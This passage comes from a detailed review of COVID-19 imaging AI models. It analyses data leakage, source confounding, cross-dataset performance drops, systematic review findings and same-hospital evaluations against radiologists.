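| Patient split, single slices | 86.6% ± 10.1 | 94.8% ± 4.5 | 79.7% ± 20.9 |
| Patient split, voting | 89.6% ± 5.1 | 92.0% ± 10.0 | 77.5% ± 23.3 |

When the data were split by patient, the error rate on single slices rose about ninefold, from 1.5% to 13.4%. Silva and colleagues concluded that networks tended to learn the patterns of individual patients instead of the patterns of COVID-19. By the formula above, a network with 86.6% accuracy on new patients would reach 98.5% if it recognised the patient in about 89% of the test slices. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a fairly ordinary amount of recognition is enough to produce the gap.

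Accuracy hardly varied across the five rounds with a random split, because every round tested the network on people whose scans it had also trained on. With a patient split, each round depended on a small group of new people, and accuracy varied by about ten points. The 86.6% estimate is therefore rough, but the drop is too large, and too consistent with the arithmetic of the split, to dismiss.

The paper on the São Paulo collection reported 97.4% accuracy. Horry and colleagues note that it does not mention splitting the data by patient. The released files did not identify the patients, so Horry's team had to split the slices at random. They got 97.5% and warned that this figure was probably too high.

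### From one slice collection to another

Silva's team then trained a network on all the São Paulo slices and tested it on the 203 test images in COVID-CT-Dataset. Its accuracy was 56.2%. It labeled 52 of the 98 COVID-19 images and 43 of the 105 others as COVID-19, so a positive result was only weak evidence of the disease.

Horry and colleagues describe this as a fall from 87.7% to 56.2%. But the 87.7% came from a network that Silva's team had trained on COVID-CT-Dataset and tuned to it, with a deeper final part and larger input images. The design used for the cross-test scored 77.3% when trained and tested on COVID-CT-Dataset, so the fairer comparison is between 77.3% and 56.2%, which is still a large gap.

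In the opposite direction, accuracy was 45.3%. The network trained on COVID-CT-Dataset flagged 54% of the infected slices from São Paulo and 64% of the uninfected ones. This is slightly worse than guessing, but not comparable to the reversal Dhont's team produced with X-rays. The 2,482 slices came from far fewer people, and a network's errors on slices from the same person tend to be correlated, so a few patients could have moved the result by several percentage points.

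Horry and colleagues ran a wider set of cross-tests, training DenseNet-121 on COVID-CT-Dataset, COVIDx CT-2A without its pneumonia images, the São Paulo slices and a private collection from Mehr Hospital in Iran. The private set had one slice, from the middle of the scan, for each of 1,245 patients, so a network could not benefit from having slices of the same patient in both the training and test data. All the slices came from the same scanner model and went through the same processing, so differences between hospitals could not help it either.

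The next table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity for images without extra processing. In every test, 50% is what guessing would achieve. (The average is calculated from the published recall figures. Plain accuracy would mislead, because the share of positives appears to have differed between tests.)

| Training collection | COVID-CT-Dataset | COVIDx CT-2A | São Paulo | Mehr Hospital |
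|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT-Dataset | 70% (internal) | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| COVIDx CT-2A | 50% | 99% (internal) | 81% | 70% |
| São Paulo | 50% | 83% | 98% (internal) | 62% |
| Mehr Hospital | 50% | 50% | 53% | 80% (internal) |

No network trained on another collection did better than guessing on COVID-CT-Dataset, the hardest of these collections and the one Silva's team used for their external test. A network trained on the São Paulo scans did much better on COVIDx CT-2A, scoring 83%. That is close to the 86.6% that Silva's team found for new patients from São Paulo. The two teams used different networks, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the apparent drop from 98% came from leakage that had inflated the internal score.

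The Mehr Hospital network scored 80% internally, lower than the São Paulo and COVIDx networks, as one would expect without leakage or source confounding. Its score may also be lower because a single middle slice shows less of the disease. The network still failed on all three other collections. Horry and colleagues attribute this to training only on middle slices, since the other collections include slices from many heights. If they are right, a CT network can fail on new images without having learned a shortcut, and we can't infer the cause from the size of the drop alone.

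Equalising the brightness did not reliably improve the São Paulo network's accuracy, which rose from 82.9% to 85.8% on COVIDx CT-2A but fell from 61.3% to 48.8% on the Mehr images.

Horry's team concluded that consistent sourcing matters more than dataset size, since the network trained on the small São Paulo collection generalized best. The cross-tests fit that conclusion, but the team's brightness measurements fit it less well. They compared the brightness of the average positive and negative images in each collection, using a statistic that is zero when the two match. It was 14.9 for COVIDx CT-2A, 7.9 for COVID-CT-Dataset and 7.4 for São Paulo, against 1.5 for Mehr Hospital. They describe the São Paulo classes as well matched and those of COVID-CT-Dataset as clearly different, although the two values are almost the same.

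### Scores that rise with the disease

Horry's team also ran a test that is harder to pass with a source shortcut. The Moscow collection contains 1,110 scans from the city's hospitals, all processed the same way. Radiologists had sorted them into five grades by lung involvement, from none visible to more than 75%. A network that only recognised the source should give similar scores to every grade, while one that had learned what the disease looks like should give higher scores to worse lungs.

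The São Paulo network's scores rose with the grade. The COVIDx network's scores hardly rose, although it had scored 99% on its internal test. This is some of the best evidence in this group of studies that a very high internal CT score can depend on something other than visible disease, and that a network can still learn real signs of disease from a more modest collection.

Horry and colleagues combined two versions of the São Paulo network and reported "predictive accuracy" of 75% for lungs without involvement and 96% for the worst grade. These headline figures need more caution because they are average scores, not shares of correct answers, and because the team chose the combination after seeing how each version performed on the Moscow scans. The worst grade also contains only two patients, according to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the same collection. The rise over the middle grades,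 from 32% to 51% to 66%, is more reliable than the 96%.

### Whole scans, split by patient

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the slice problem by giving their network up to 128 slices at once and never putting the same patient in both the training and test data. They used scans from their own hospital in Texas, from CC-CCII and from COVID-CTset, which came from one medical centre in Sari, Iran. A fourth set, from Moscow, supplied only positives because the team excluded scans graded as having no visible pneumonia, since some of those patients might have been infected and others not.

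| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same collection | Accuracy on the same patients |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.83 | 87% |
| CC-CCII | 0.99 | 97% |
| COVID-CTset | 0.87 | 86% |

For every network, the AUC fell close to 0.5 on collections that had supplied none of its training scans. The lowest accuracy was 38%, for the Iranian network on the Texas patients. Accuracy could be this low without the network's ranking being reversed, because 20 of the 68 Texas test patients had COVID-19 and a network that called all 68 positive would have been right for 29%.

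Training on several collections improved performance only on those collections. A network trained on the Texas and CC-CCII scans reached 93% accuracy in Texas and 96% on CC-CCII, better than the Texas network on its own patients and about as good as the CC-CCII network. Its AUC on collections left out of training was again near 0.5. Similarly, when Ben Ahmed's team trained their network on extra X-rays from two new sources, this fixed its failures on those sources. Adding the Moscow positives did not reliably help, which might be expected because that source supplies only one class.

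These results show that slice leakage doesn't fully explain the CT models' poor performance, but they don't identify the cause. Nguyen and colleagues suggest differences in the patients and in how hospitals acquire and reconstruct scans. The Texas data could also have contained a shortcut within a single hospital, because the positives dated from March to November 2020 and the negatives from spring 2019. Doctors often ordered the 2020 scans to look for blood clots in the lungs, and some scans in the collection used an injected contrast agent that brightens the vessels. If contrast was more common among the infected patients, a network could have used it to identify them. The study did not test this, but an internal AUC of 0.83 suggests that no such cue was decisive.

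Other whole-scan results were better. *Assisting scalable diagnosis automatically via CT images in the combat against COVID-19* describes a network trained on 920 patients with COVID-19 and 1,073 with other pneumonias. On an independent set of 522 patients, it was 94.3% accurate, with an AUC of 0.98. By 23 March 2020, six hospitals had used the system 11,966 times, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89% measured against PCR. The system is less likely to have achieved these results by recognising where scans came from, since a hospital's scans carry the same marks whether or not the patient is infected. Pooling the six hospitals could still inflate the figures if their infection rates differed greatly, as Zech's team found for pneumonia. Even so, these results are evidence against the view that every CT model failed outside the laboratory.

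### Infected patients abroad, controls in the United States

DeGrave's team warned that developers had also trained CT systems on data in which the source was correlated with the disease. Their example was *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT* (Harmon, Sanford and colleagues, 2020). Harmon's team used scans from 2,617 patients and trained a network on data from several countries, aiming to make it work in new hospitals.

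The COVID-19 patients and the controls used for training came from different countries. The patients came from Hubei in China, Milan and Tokyo. The controls came from a hospital in Syracuse, New York, from the US National Institutes of Health and from LIDC, a public set of scans with lung nodules. Of the 326 infected patients in the main test, 325 came from abroad and one from Syracuse. A network could therefore have identified most of the infected patients by learning to tell the hospitals apart, with little ability to recognise pneumonia.

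Harmon and colleagues cropped each scan to the lungs, partly to remove objects such as the isolation bags around patients in Hubei. They also varied brightness, contrast and noise during training to hide image features specific to each centre. Their better network used the whole cropped scan and was 90.8% accurate on the main test, with a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 93% and an AUC of 0.949. A second version, which used several blocks of the lungs with the surroundings masked out, was 88.9% accurate.

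They also report two tests on patients from hospitals that had supplied no training scans. The first used 15 COVID-19 patients from a second hospital in Milan. The networks found only eight or nine of them (53% to 60%), although ten had advanced pneumonia in both lungs. For the second, the team retrained both networks without the 109 Tokyo patients and then tested them on those patients. The whole-scan network found 87 (80%) and the masked one found 74 (68%). Overall AUC hardly changed, at 0.941 for the whole-scan network.

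Harmon and colleagues thought the network appeared to generalise well to scans from Tokyo, but only the infected patients in that test were new. The controls came from the American sources used in training. A network that recognised those sources would have kept its high specificity, and it could have labelled the unfamiliar Japanese scans positive by default. They acknowledged that drawing positives and negatives from separate populations limited what they could say about new hospitals.

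Other work has the same gap. Mulrenan and colleagues' review lists an external test for six of its 12 CT studies, compared with one of its 11 X-ray studies. But in one of those six, a South Korean study that is evidently Ko and colleagues', the external test consisted of 264 COVID-19 images from published papers. It included no uninfected patients, so a network that answered "COVID-19" every time would have had a perfect score.

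Source also predicted the label in the test that Yang's team ran. To answer criticism of using images from published figures, they tested on original hospital scans, but the 173 positive slices came from four patients in a collection called COVID-Seg, and 164 of the 168 negative slices came from LUNA. Their final network, which reached an AUC of 0.98, had trained on other COVID-Seg slices as positives and other LUNA slices as negatives. So 337 of the 341 test slices came from a source that had only one label in training. Their radiologist judged this performance good enough for clinical use. He had also told them that CT can't show which virus is causing a pneumonia. The test didn't require the network to identify the virus, because the negatives were normal lungs and lung cancer.

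### Did Harmon's network use the source?

The network made both false positives and false negatives. If it had treated every foreign scan as positive, it would not have missed six or seven of the 15 patients in the second Milan hospital. It could instead have learned features specific to particular hospitals' scans, in which case scans from a new hospital might resemble either class.

The false alarm rate also varied with the reason for the scan, from 2.7% for some general examinations to 27.3% in acute and trauma care. Most of these patients came from Syracuse, so the network was evidently responding to something besides the hospital, perhaps changes in the lungs or the equipment used in emergencies.

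The results for other pneumonias are more suspicious. Only 28 of the 533 control scans used for training showed a known pneumonia, so the network had few training examples of opacities without COVID-19. If it relied on opacities, it should have flagged many of the 140 Syracuse patients with other pneumonias, but it flagged about 10%. The rate was lowest for viral pneumonia, at 3 of 61 patients, compared with 7 of 51 for bacterial pneumonia, even though viral pneumonias look most like COVID-19. Harmon and colleagues took this as a sign that AI might help with a distinction radiologists find difficult, but a network that had learned to treat Syracuse scans as negative would produce the same low rates.

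The study's results cannot separate these explanations, because no hospital supplied a useful number of patients in both classes. DeGrave and colleagues experimented only on X-rays. Their warning about CT is a reasonable inference from how the data were assembled, but they did not show that a CT network took the shortcut.

Swapping the sources of positive and negative scans, as Dhont's team did with X-rays, would show whether CT models fail in the same way. Nguyen's Texas and Chinese collections each contain infected and uninfected patients, so a researcher could train a network on Texas positives and Chinese negatives, then test it on Chinese positives and Texas negatives. A score well below chance would suggest that the network relied on the source of the scans, as a similar score did with X-rays.

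## What did the systematic reviews conclude?

Two large reviews of the models described in 2020 found no COVID-19 imaging model that hospitals could rely on. Roberts and colleagues judged none of the models they reviewed to be of potential clinical use. An international group publishing in the *BMJ* rated every diagnostic model it assessed at high or unclear risk of bias. Both groups examined how the studies were designed and reported, but didn't run the models themselves. Their findings are a good reason to distrust the models' high scores, but don't prove that any particular model relied on a shortcut.

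### From 2,212 papers to 62

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from X-rays or CT scans. According to the published review, they found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and reviewed 62 in detail. The breakdown below comes from their January 2021 preprint, which covered 61 papers, so the published sub-counts may differ slightly.

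| Stage | Papers left | Papers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2,212 | – |
| Duplicates | 2,150 | 62 |
| Titles and abstracts | 415 | 1,735 off-topic |
| Full text | 319 | 96 ineligible |
| Quality of documentation | 61 | 258 |

The last stage removed four-fifths of the papers that reached it. For deep-learning papers, Roberts and colleagues used CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, which sets out what authors should report about their data, model and tests. The team made eight of its items mandatory because readers would need them to repeat the work. Of 254 deep-learning papers, 215 dropped out. About half of these (110) failed at least three mandatory items, but roughly 56 failed only one. The most frequent gaps were how the developers had chosen their final model (132 papers), how they had processed the images (125) and how they had trained the network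 (105). (The preprint's discussion calls image processing "by far the most common" reason for exclusion, but the counts put it second.)

Another 68 papers used older methods, three of them alongside deep learning. With these methods, researchers measure chosen features of an image, such as the texture of a patch of lung, and feed the measurements into a statistical model. Roberts's team scored these papers on the Radiomic Quality Score (RQS), which has a maximum of 36 points and gives points for steps such as validating the model and reducing the number of features. To pass, a paper needed only 6 points and a clear account of its data, but 44 of the 68 failed.

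A paper failed this stage if its text did not describe the method well enough for others to reproduce it. Roberts and colleagues ignored details that appeared only in the developers' online code. They stress that failing was not a judgement on a paper's quality or impact.

### What the bias assessment found

The team then assessed the remaining papers with PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool. Reviewers use it to rate each of four parts of a study, called domains, as having a low, unclear or high risk of distorting the reported performance.

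| Domain | What reviewers ask | Low risk | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the patients represent those the model is meant for? | 6 | 10 unclear, 45 high |
| Predictors | Did researchers define and measure the model's inputs properly? | 19 | 38 unclear, 4 high |
| Outcomes | Is the diagnosis reliable, and independent of the inputs? | 24 | 26 unclear, 11 high |
| Analysis | Were there enough patients and a sound test? | 10 | 51 unclear or high |

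54 of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one domain, and the other seven had at least one unclear rating. The participants domain covers many of the faults that make shortcuts possible. Papers did badly in this domain if they used public repositories that anyone could contribute to, left out some patients without explaining why, or compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who didn't.

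The outcomes ratings depended on where the data came from. Of the 32 papers that used private data, 23 confirmed COVID-19 with RT-PCR or antibody tests and were rated at low risk of bias. Of the 32 that used public data (three papers used both), 27 were rated at unclear risk because they trusted the diagnoses given by whoever compiled the dataset. A few papers derived the diagnosis from the same images the model was supposed to diagnose, which makes a model look better than it is.

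Most papers gave little evidence about how a model would perform elsewhere. Forty-seven tested their models only internally. Among the 37 deep-learning papers, 26 did not report the age, sex or other characteristics of the patients in each part of the data, and 23 gave no confidence intervals. None of the 24 papers on older methods tested its model prospectively, on patients enrolled after the researchers had planned the study.

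Roberts and colleagues concluded that no paper combined a reproducible description, good methods and enough external validation to justify wider use.

### The living review in the *BMJ*

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, covered a wider range of models, including those based on symptoms and blood tests. They updated this living review as new studies appeared. They also used PROBAST, but they did not exclude badly described models before rating them. They counted models instead of papers.

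| | Third update | Final update (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| End of main search | 1 July 2020 | 17 February 2021 |
| Models or validations included | 232 | 731 |
| Diagnostic models based on imaging | 75 | 75 |
| Assessed for bias in that update | All 232 | 606 prognostic ones |
| Low risk | 0 | 29 |
| Unclear risk | 6 | 32 |
| High risk | 226 | 545 |

The number of imaging models didn't change because the team stopped adding diagnostic models after the third update. Wynants and colleagues explain that COVID-19 tests were widely available by then, so they concentrated on models that predict who will become infected or seriously ill. The 29 low-risk results in the final update therefore don't cover networks that detect COVID-19 on scans. Seven were new models that used information such as age, blood results and oxygen levels. One of these also used whether an X-ray showed abnormal patches in the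 lungs, as one of many inputs for predicting deterioration. The other 22 were tests of existing models, all from one study of 411 patients at a British centre.

In the third update of their review, Wynants and colleagues found that 73% of the 75 diagnostic imaging models came from studies with an inappropriate or unclear design. Their main example was a case-control design, in which researchers separately recruit people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. In a cohort study, researchers instead enroll everyone who arrives with suspected COVID-19 and then find out who has it. For 52% of the models, it was often unclear whether the controls came from the patients the model was meant to serve.

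A pooled dataset with positives from the GitHub collection and negatives from an NIH archive is a case-control design in which the cases and controls also come from different hospitals. Reviewers can therefore use PROBAST to identify a design that allows source confounding, but not to determine whether a network relied on differences between the sources.

The review also found that only one imaging model had a calibration plot, which shows whether predicted risks match observed ones. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of COVID-19, about 30 of them will have it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly wrong about their risk. Such errors matter most when a hospital uses the model on a group in which the disease is much rarer than in the training data.

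### Badly reported, biased, or using a shortcut

A paper's CLAIM result doesn't show whether its model works. If a paper doesn't say how the images were resized, it fails CLAIM and other researchers can't repeat the work exactly, but the model may work perfectly well. A paper about a useless model trained on adult COVID-19 patients and healthy toddlers could meet all eight mandatory requirements if it carefully documented every step of the training.

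PROBAST would flag a study that used young children as controls, but a high risk of bias is a judgement about the study's design. It means the model's score could easily be wrong, but it doesn't show how wrong or why. To find out whether a network uses a shortcut, researchers have to experiment on it, for instance by exchanging the data sources, as Dhont's team did, or by swapping laterality tokens, as DeGrave's team did. Roberts and colleagues did neither, so they based their warning about models trained with child controls on what they inferred from the dataset.

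Nobody has demonstrated a shortcut in each of the 62 papers, although the inference is a good one. DeGrave and colleagues audited networks they had trained themselves. Outside researchers would have struggled to test most of the original models, because only 13 of the 61 papers in the preprint came with public code, and only seven of those included the trained model.

The reviews cover many papers but provide little information about what each network learned. Experiments provide that information for a few networks, which represent a small part of the literature. The reviews and experiments support each other because the datasets that reviewers criticised are often the ones that produced shortcuts in experiments.

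### Were the reviewers too strict?

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their documentation rules excluded high-quality papers from leading journals, including *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. They also say many more papers would have passed with another sentence or two about resizing, cropping and normalising the images. CLAIM was also harder to satisfy than RQS. Only 15% of the deep-learning papers passed CLAIM, while 35% of the older-method papers passed RQS.

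"None" therefore applies only to the 62 papers the team assessed for bias, not to all 415 that survived the first screening or to the full 2,212. Some of the excluded papers may have described useful models. But the strict documentation rules can't fully explain the result, because Wynants's team had no such rules and still found no diagnostic model at low risk of bias. Their imaging search ended three months earlier, so their review can't show whether the same was true of papers published that summer.

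The objection to the sample-size rule is also partly right. PROBAST's usual guidance is based on events per variable, the number of patients with the disease divided by the number of inputs the model might use. Roberts's team required at least 20, so a model with five inputs would need 100 infected patients. The rule makes little sense for a neural network. If each adjustable weight counted as a variable, a network with a million weights would need 20 million infected patients, yet much larger networks often work well on new data after training on far fewer examples.

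The team therefore substituted a rough rule, rating papers with fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as high risk on this question and those with more than 2,000 as low risk. They admit that it is hard to know in advance how many images a network needs. But dropping the question would clear few papers, because 55 of the 61 had a high or unclear rating in the participants domain, which does not consider sample size. If anything, the rule is too lenient on large pooled datasets, since adding thousands of images from the same sources does not make a shortcut less useful to a network.

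A third problem, which affects both reviews, is that reviewers can't describe in words the features a deep network uses, because they are derived from the pixels during training. Roberts's team therefore rated the predictors domain as unclear for every paper that used deep-learning features, and Wynants's team did the same for every diagnostic imaging model. No deep-learning paper could have been rated low-risk in all four domains, so the absence of low-risk papers is weaker evidence than it looks, and the 54 papers rated high-risk are more informative. Wynants and colleagues found that rating the predictors more generously would not have improved the overall ratings of the models in their review.

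### What Roberts and colleagues recommended

The reviews urged caution with public repositories, warned against Frankenstein datasets, and advised developers to match the age and sex of infected patients and controls. They also warned of a less obvious risk, community-wide overfitting. If hundreds of teams compete on one public dataset, some will score highly partly by luck, even if each team keeps its own test images separate, and journals and readers will notice those teams. Testing the models on a new private dataset would help reveal which gains were real.

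They proposed testing models on X-rays from before the pandemic, for which any positive result must be false. This is a useful check on whether a model confuses COVID-19 with older illnesses. It could miss source confounding, though, because many pooled datasets took their negatives from pre-pandemic archives. A network that had learned to recognise NIH images could correctly classify more of them as negative without using any information from the lungs.

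Other recommendations cover how developers test models and report performance. Teams should choose the threshold for a positive result on the development data, then report sensitivity and specificity on both the validation and test data. If they choose it after seeing the test results, the model will look better than it would in use. They should also report confidence intervals and keep all of a patient's images in the same part of the data.

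Developers should not claim that a model beats RT-PCR if the labels came from RT-PCR. If the test misses an infected patient and the model detects the disease, the researchers will count the model's correct answer as a false positive, so the comparison can never show the model to be better.

Roberts and colleagues also recommended saliency maps or similar explanations, which they considered necessary for clinical use. Later experiments make this the least convincing of their recommendations. Maps have exposed shortcuts outside the lungs, but Sadre's team showed that a network may not need the lungs to classify an image, even when its maps highlight them.

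They suggested that journals use both medical and machine-learning reviewers. They also thought a database with checked submissions would be more useful to the field than immediately releasing images of doubtful quality.

### Have later reviews found better practice?

Later reviews of COVID-19 models disagree, partly because they combine several ratings into one in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chest X-ray for the Diagnosis of COVID-19*, a 2023 meta-analysis, pooled nine studies with 39,603 participants and rated 90% as having a low overall risk of bias. It used QUADAS-2, a tool for judging diagnostic test studies on patient selection, the test being studied, the reference diagnosis, and the timing and handling of patients. Unlike PROBAST, QUADAS-2 has no domain for how researchers built and analysed a prediction model, so *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Deep Learning Prediction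 Models on COVID-19 Severity* used PROBAST as well.

The rule for the overall rating can matter even more. *Prognosis of COVID-19 using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used a version of QUADAS adapted for AI and counted a study as low risk overall if at least three of its four domains were low risk. Under that rule, a study could recruit the wrong patients and still be rated low risk. In Wynants's final update, 151 of the 606 prognostic models were rated low risk in every domain except analysis. The three-out-of-four rule would have moved all of them into the low-risk group, which had only 29 models.

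The most recent evidence on COVID-19 detectors is less encouraging. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging* (Chapman, Willner and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies from a search that ran to October 2025. It also used QUADAS-2, but rated five studies at high risk of bias and six as unclear. Three of the four studies from 2024 and 2025 were at high risk, compared with two of the seven older ones. These ratings show no sign of improvement, though 11 studies are too few to show a decline. Chapman and colleagues also say their review was not systematic.

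Their tables also give reason to be wary of the highest scores. One 2024 study reported accuracies above 99% on both X-rays and CT scans but had a high risk of bias in all four domains. A 2025 study, whose risk of bias was low in three domains and unclear in the fourth, reported 76.4%. However, the tasks differed, since the first study distinguished COVID-19 from normal scans and the second distinguished it from other viral pneumonias.

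Reviewers can give a study a reasonable rating and still miss source confounding. Chapman and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias in Harmon's CT study as unclear, had little concern about the suitability of its patients, and cited it as an example of the advantages of multinational data. But most of the countries in that study supplied either infected patients or controls, not both. To notice this, a reviewer would have to check where each class came from, which a general question about patient selection may not prompt them to do.

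Reviews of other kinds of medical AI have found similar faults, so the pandemic can't be the only cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Ovarian Cancer Histopathology* (2023) used PROBAST on 45 papers and rated 37 at high risk of bias and eight as unclear. The COVID-19 papers still seem unusually badly documented. In *Review and Recommendations for using Artificial Intelligence in Intracoronary Optical Coherence Tomography* (2025), which covers scans taken inside the heart's arteries, 36 of 68 deep-learning papers (53%) failed a CLAIM check, compared with 85% in Roberts's preprint. Only three of those 36 failed three or more items. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have made different items mandatory.

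External testing remains uncommon in at least some fields. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, published in October 2025, screened 318 records and rejected 211 because they had no external validation. Some of those 211 may have had an external test that their abstracts didn't mention. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, from September 2026, found an external test in only two of 61 studies.

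The tools for judging such studies have changed. CLAIM's developers have amended it since 2020, according to *MRI deep learning models for assisted diagnosis of knee pathologies*. PROBAST+AI, a newer version of PROBAST, rates a model's development separately from its evaluation. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, used it and found 64 studies at high risk of bias in development and 50 in evaluation. Separate ratings would suit COVID-19 imaging, where a team might train a network on a poor pooled dataset but test it properly on patients from a single hospital. The development would deserve a poor rating, but a disappointing test result could still be trustworthy.

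## How well do models do when all patients come from the same hospitals?

When infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals, X-ray models mostly had AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.9 and did roughly as well as radiologists reading the same images. Those AUCs are well below the near-perfect scores on pooled datasets. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because the same-hospital studies usually included mildly ill patients whose X-rays show few or no signs of the disease.

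### How accurately people read the images

The broadest estimate comes from *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022), a Cochrane systematic review by Ebrahimzadeh, Islam and colleagues. They searched for studies up to February 2021 and pooled those of people with suspected COVID-19. They excluded case-control studies and studies that had dropped participants with normal images, because both make the task look easier than it is in a hospital.

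| | Chest X-ray | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 17 | 69 |
| Participants | 8,529 | 28,285 |
| Share with COVID-19 | 62% | 51% |
| Pooled sensitivity (95% interval) | 73.1% (64.1–80.5) | 86.9% (83.6–89.6) |
| Sensitivity in single studies | 44–94% | 45–100% |
| Pooled specificity (95% interval) | 73.3% (61.9–82.2) | 78.3% (73.7–82.3) |
| Specificity in single studies | 24–93% | 10–99% |

The pooled sensitivity and specificity of X-ray are almost equal, so a reader who matched them would be right about 73% of the time, however common the disease was. In people without symptoms, CT had a pooled sensitivity of only 56%. Cochrane's *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, a plain-language version of the review, concludes that CT is better at ruling out COVID-19 than at distinguishing it from other lung infections.

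These averages are uncertain because about half of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they selected participants, and because the estimates changed a lot between editions. The first edition, in September 2020, put the specificity of CT at 18.1%, with an interval from 3.7% to 55.8%, according to *The Many Faces of COVID-19 at a Glance* (Al Khalil, Absi and colleagues, 2021). The March 2021 edition put the sensitivity of X-ray at 80.6%, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of thoracic imaging modalities for the detection of COVID-19* (2022).

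Two radiologists scored lower in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022). They read the X-rays of 948 emergency patients who were short of breath and identified COVID-19 pneumonia with a sensitivity of 50.6% and a specificity of 73%. A commercial program that detects pneumonia of any kind had an AUC of 0.923 on the same images. The program's task was easier because it didn't have to identify the cause, and the researchers judged it against the radiologists' readings instead of a laboratory test.

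### Models tested within one hospital or region

Dhont's team, whose exchange of sources exposed the shortcut in pooled data, also trained networks with both classes from BIMCV, the Valencian databank. On held-out BIMCV images, Dhont and colleagues found a recall of 59% to 71% for the four networks. Their precision implies a specificity of 65% to 81%. (The paper's discussion gives 56% to 76%, which doesn't match its own table.)

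On COVIDxB8, the same networks had a recall of 57% to 72%, and Dhont's team called their performance relatively consistent. That description fits their recall, but their false alarm rates, calculated from the same table, now ranged from about 13% for DenseNet201 to 52% for VGG19. When the team lowered the threshold until the networks caught 90% of the infected patients, precision on the unfamiliar dataset was only 0.51 to 0.58. With equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, this means the networks also flagged 65% to 86% of the uninfected patients.

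There is another reason to doubt that the BIMCV networks' results reflect only disease detection. COVIDxB8 probably contains sicker patients, so a network that had learned the signs of COVID-19 should have found more of them, but none of the four found noticeably more. Their heat maps also often highlighted areas outside the lungs. Taking both classes from one databank removes the largest benefit of recognising the source, but a network may still pick up other cues.

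Tabik, Sevillano-García and colleagues (2020), in *COVIDGR dataset and COVID-SDNet methodology for predicting COVID-19*, controlled the images more tightly. They worked with radiologists at one hospital in Granada to collect 426 positive and 426 negative X-rays, all PA and all from the same equipment, so a model couldn't infer the diagnosis from the projection or the make of machine. Women made up 56% of the negatives and 45% of the positives, but guessing from sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.56. The dataset's description doesn't give dates for the uninfected patients' X-rays, so practice may have changed between the negative and positive images.

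The radiologists graded each infected patient's X-ray by giving each lung 0 to 4 points for the extent of haze and consolidation and adding the two scores. Tabik's team cropped the images to a rectangle around the lungs, used two generators to exaggerate the differences between the classes, and classified the resulting images with a ResNet-50. The table shows how often the system recognised infected patients at each grade.

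| Grade | Points | Images | Recognised as COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray, positive RT-PCR | 0 | 76 | 28.4% |
| Mild | 1–2 | 100 | 61.8% |
| Moderate | 3–5 | 171 | 86.9% |
| Severe | 6–8 | 79 | 97.7% |

Weighting these results by the number of images gives an overall sensitivity of about 73%, the same as the Cochrane figure. (Maguolo and Nanni's 66% for mild cases presumably comes from an earlier version of the paper.) The network could have reached 28.4% for normal-looking X-rays without detecting any disease in them if it also wrongly flagged about 28% of uninfected patients, so the figure needn't mean that it detected signs radiologists had missed.

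Murphy, Smits and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*, tested CAD4COVID-XRay against six readers, five of them chest radiologists. The Dutch company Thirona had adapted the software from a program that detects tuberculosis. Its training data partly confounded diagnosis with image source. The final round of training used 416 positive and 191 negative images from one hospital, plus 96 COVID-19 images from elsewhere and 291 pre-pandemic negatives from another hospital.

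All the test images came from the emergency department of Jeroen Bosch Hospital, which had supplied no training images. The patients had respiratory symptoms and were imaged in March and early April 2020. Of these, 223 tested positive by RT-PCR and 231 tested negative. Because both groups came from the same hospital, the model could not separate them by recognising the hospital. The projection might have helped it a little, since the hospital took both AP and PA images.

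CAD4COVID-XRay had an AUC of 0.81. Its specificity was 78% at a threshold that detected 75% of infected patients, and 61% at one that detected 85%. The readers did about as well in the middle of this range. When they counted any abnormality as positive, they detected 80% to 88% of infected patients with a specificity of 26% to 47%, and the software produced significantly fewer false positives at the same sensitivities. At the strictest setting, one reader had a higher specificity than the software, 93% compared with 84%.

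The team excluded 87 images that didn't show the whole lungs or that staff had taken for other purposes, such as checking a tube. It also excluded 14 that at least one reader found unreadable. An emergency department would have to deal with some of those images. Three authors worked for Thirona and a fourth consulted for it, though the others controlled the data.

DeepCOVID-XR, which Wehbe and colleagues at Northwestern University described in 2020, had more data from a single hospital system. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reports 17,002 X-rays from February to April, of which 5,445 were positive. The researchers compared the model with five chest radiologists on 300 randomly chosen test images, 134 of them positive. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* lists a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 92% for the model, against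 70% and 89% for the radiologists' consensus.

CIDRAP reported that the system was slightly more accurate than the radiologists as a group (82% against 81%), a difference of about three images. The difference in AUC (0.88 against 0.85) was not statistically significant. The system's speed advantage was clearer, as it took 18 minutes to do a job that took each radiologist two and a half to three and a half hours.

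| Study | Design | Test patients or images | Reference test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhont and colleagues | Four networks, both classes from one regional databank | 300 positive, 300 negative images | RT-PCR on the same day | Sensitivity 59–71%, specificity 65–81% |
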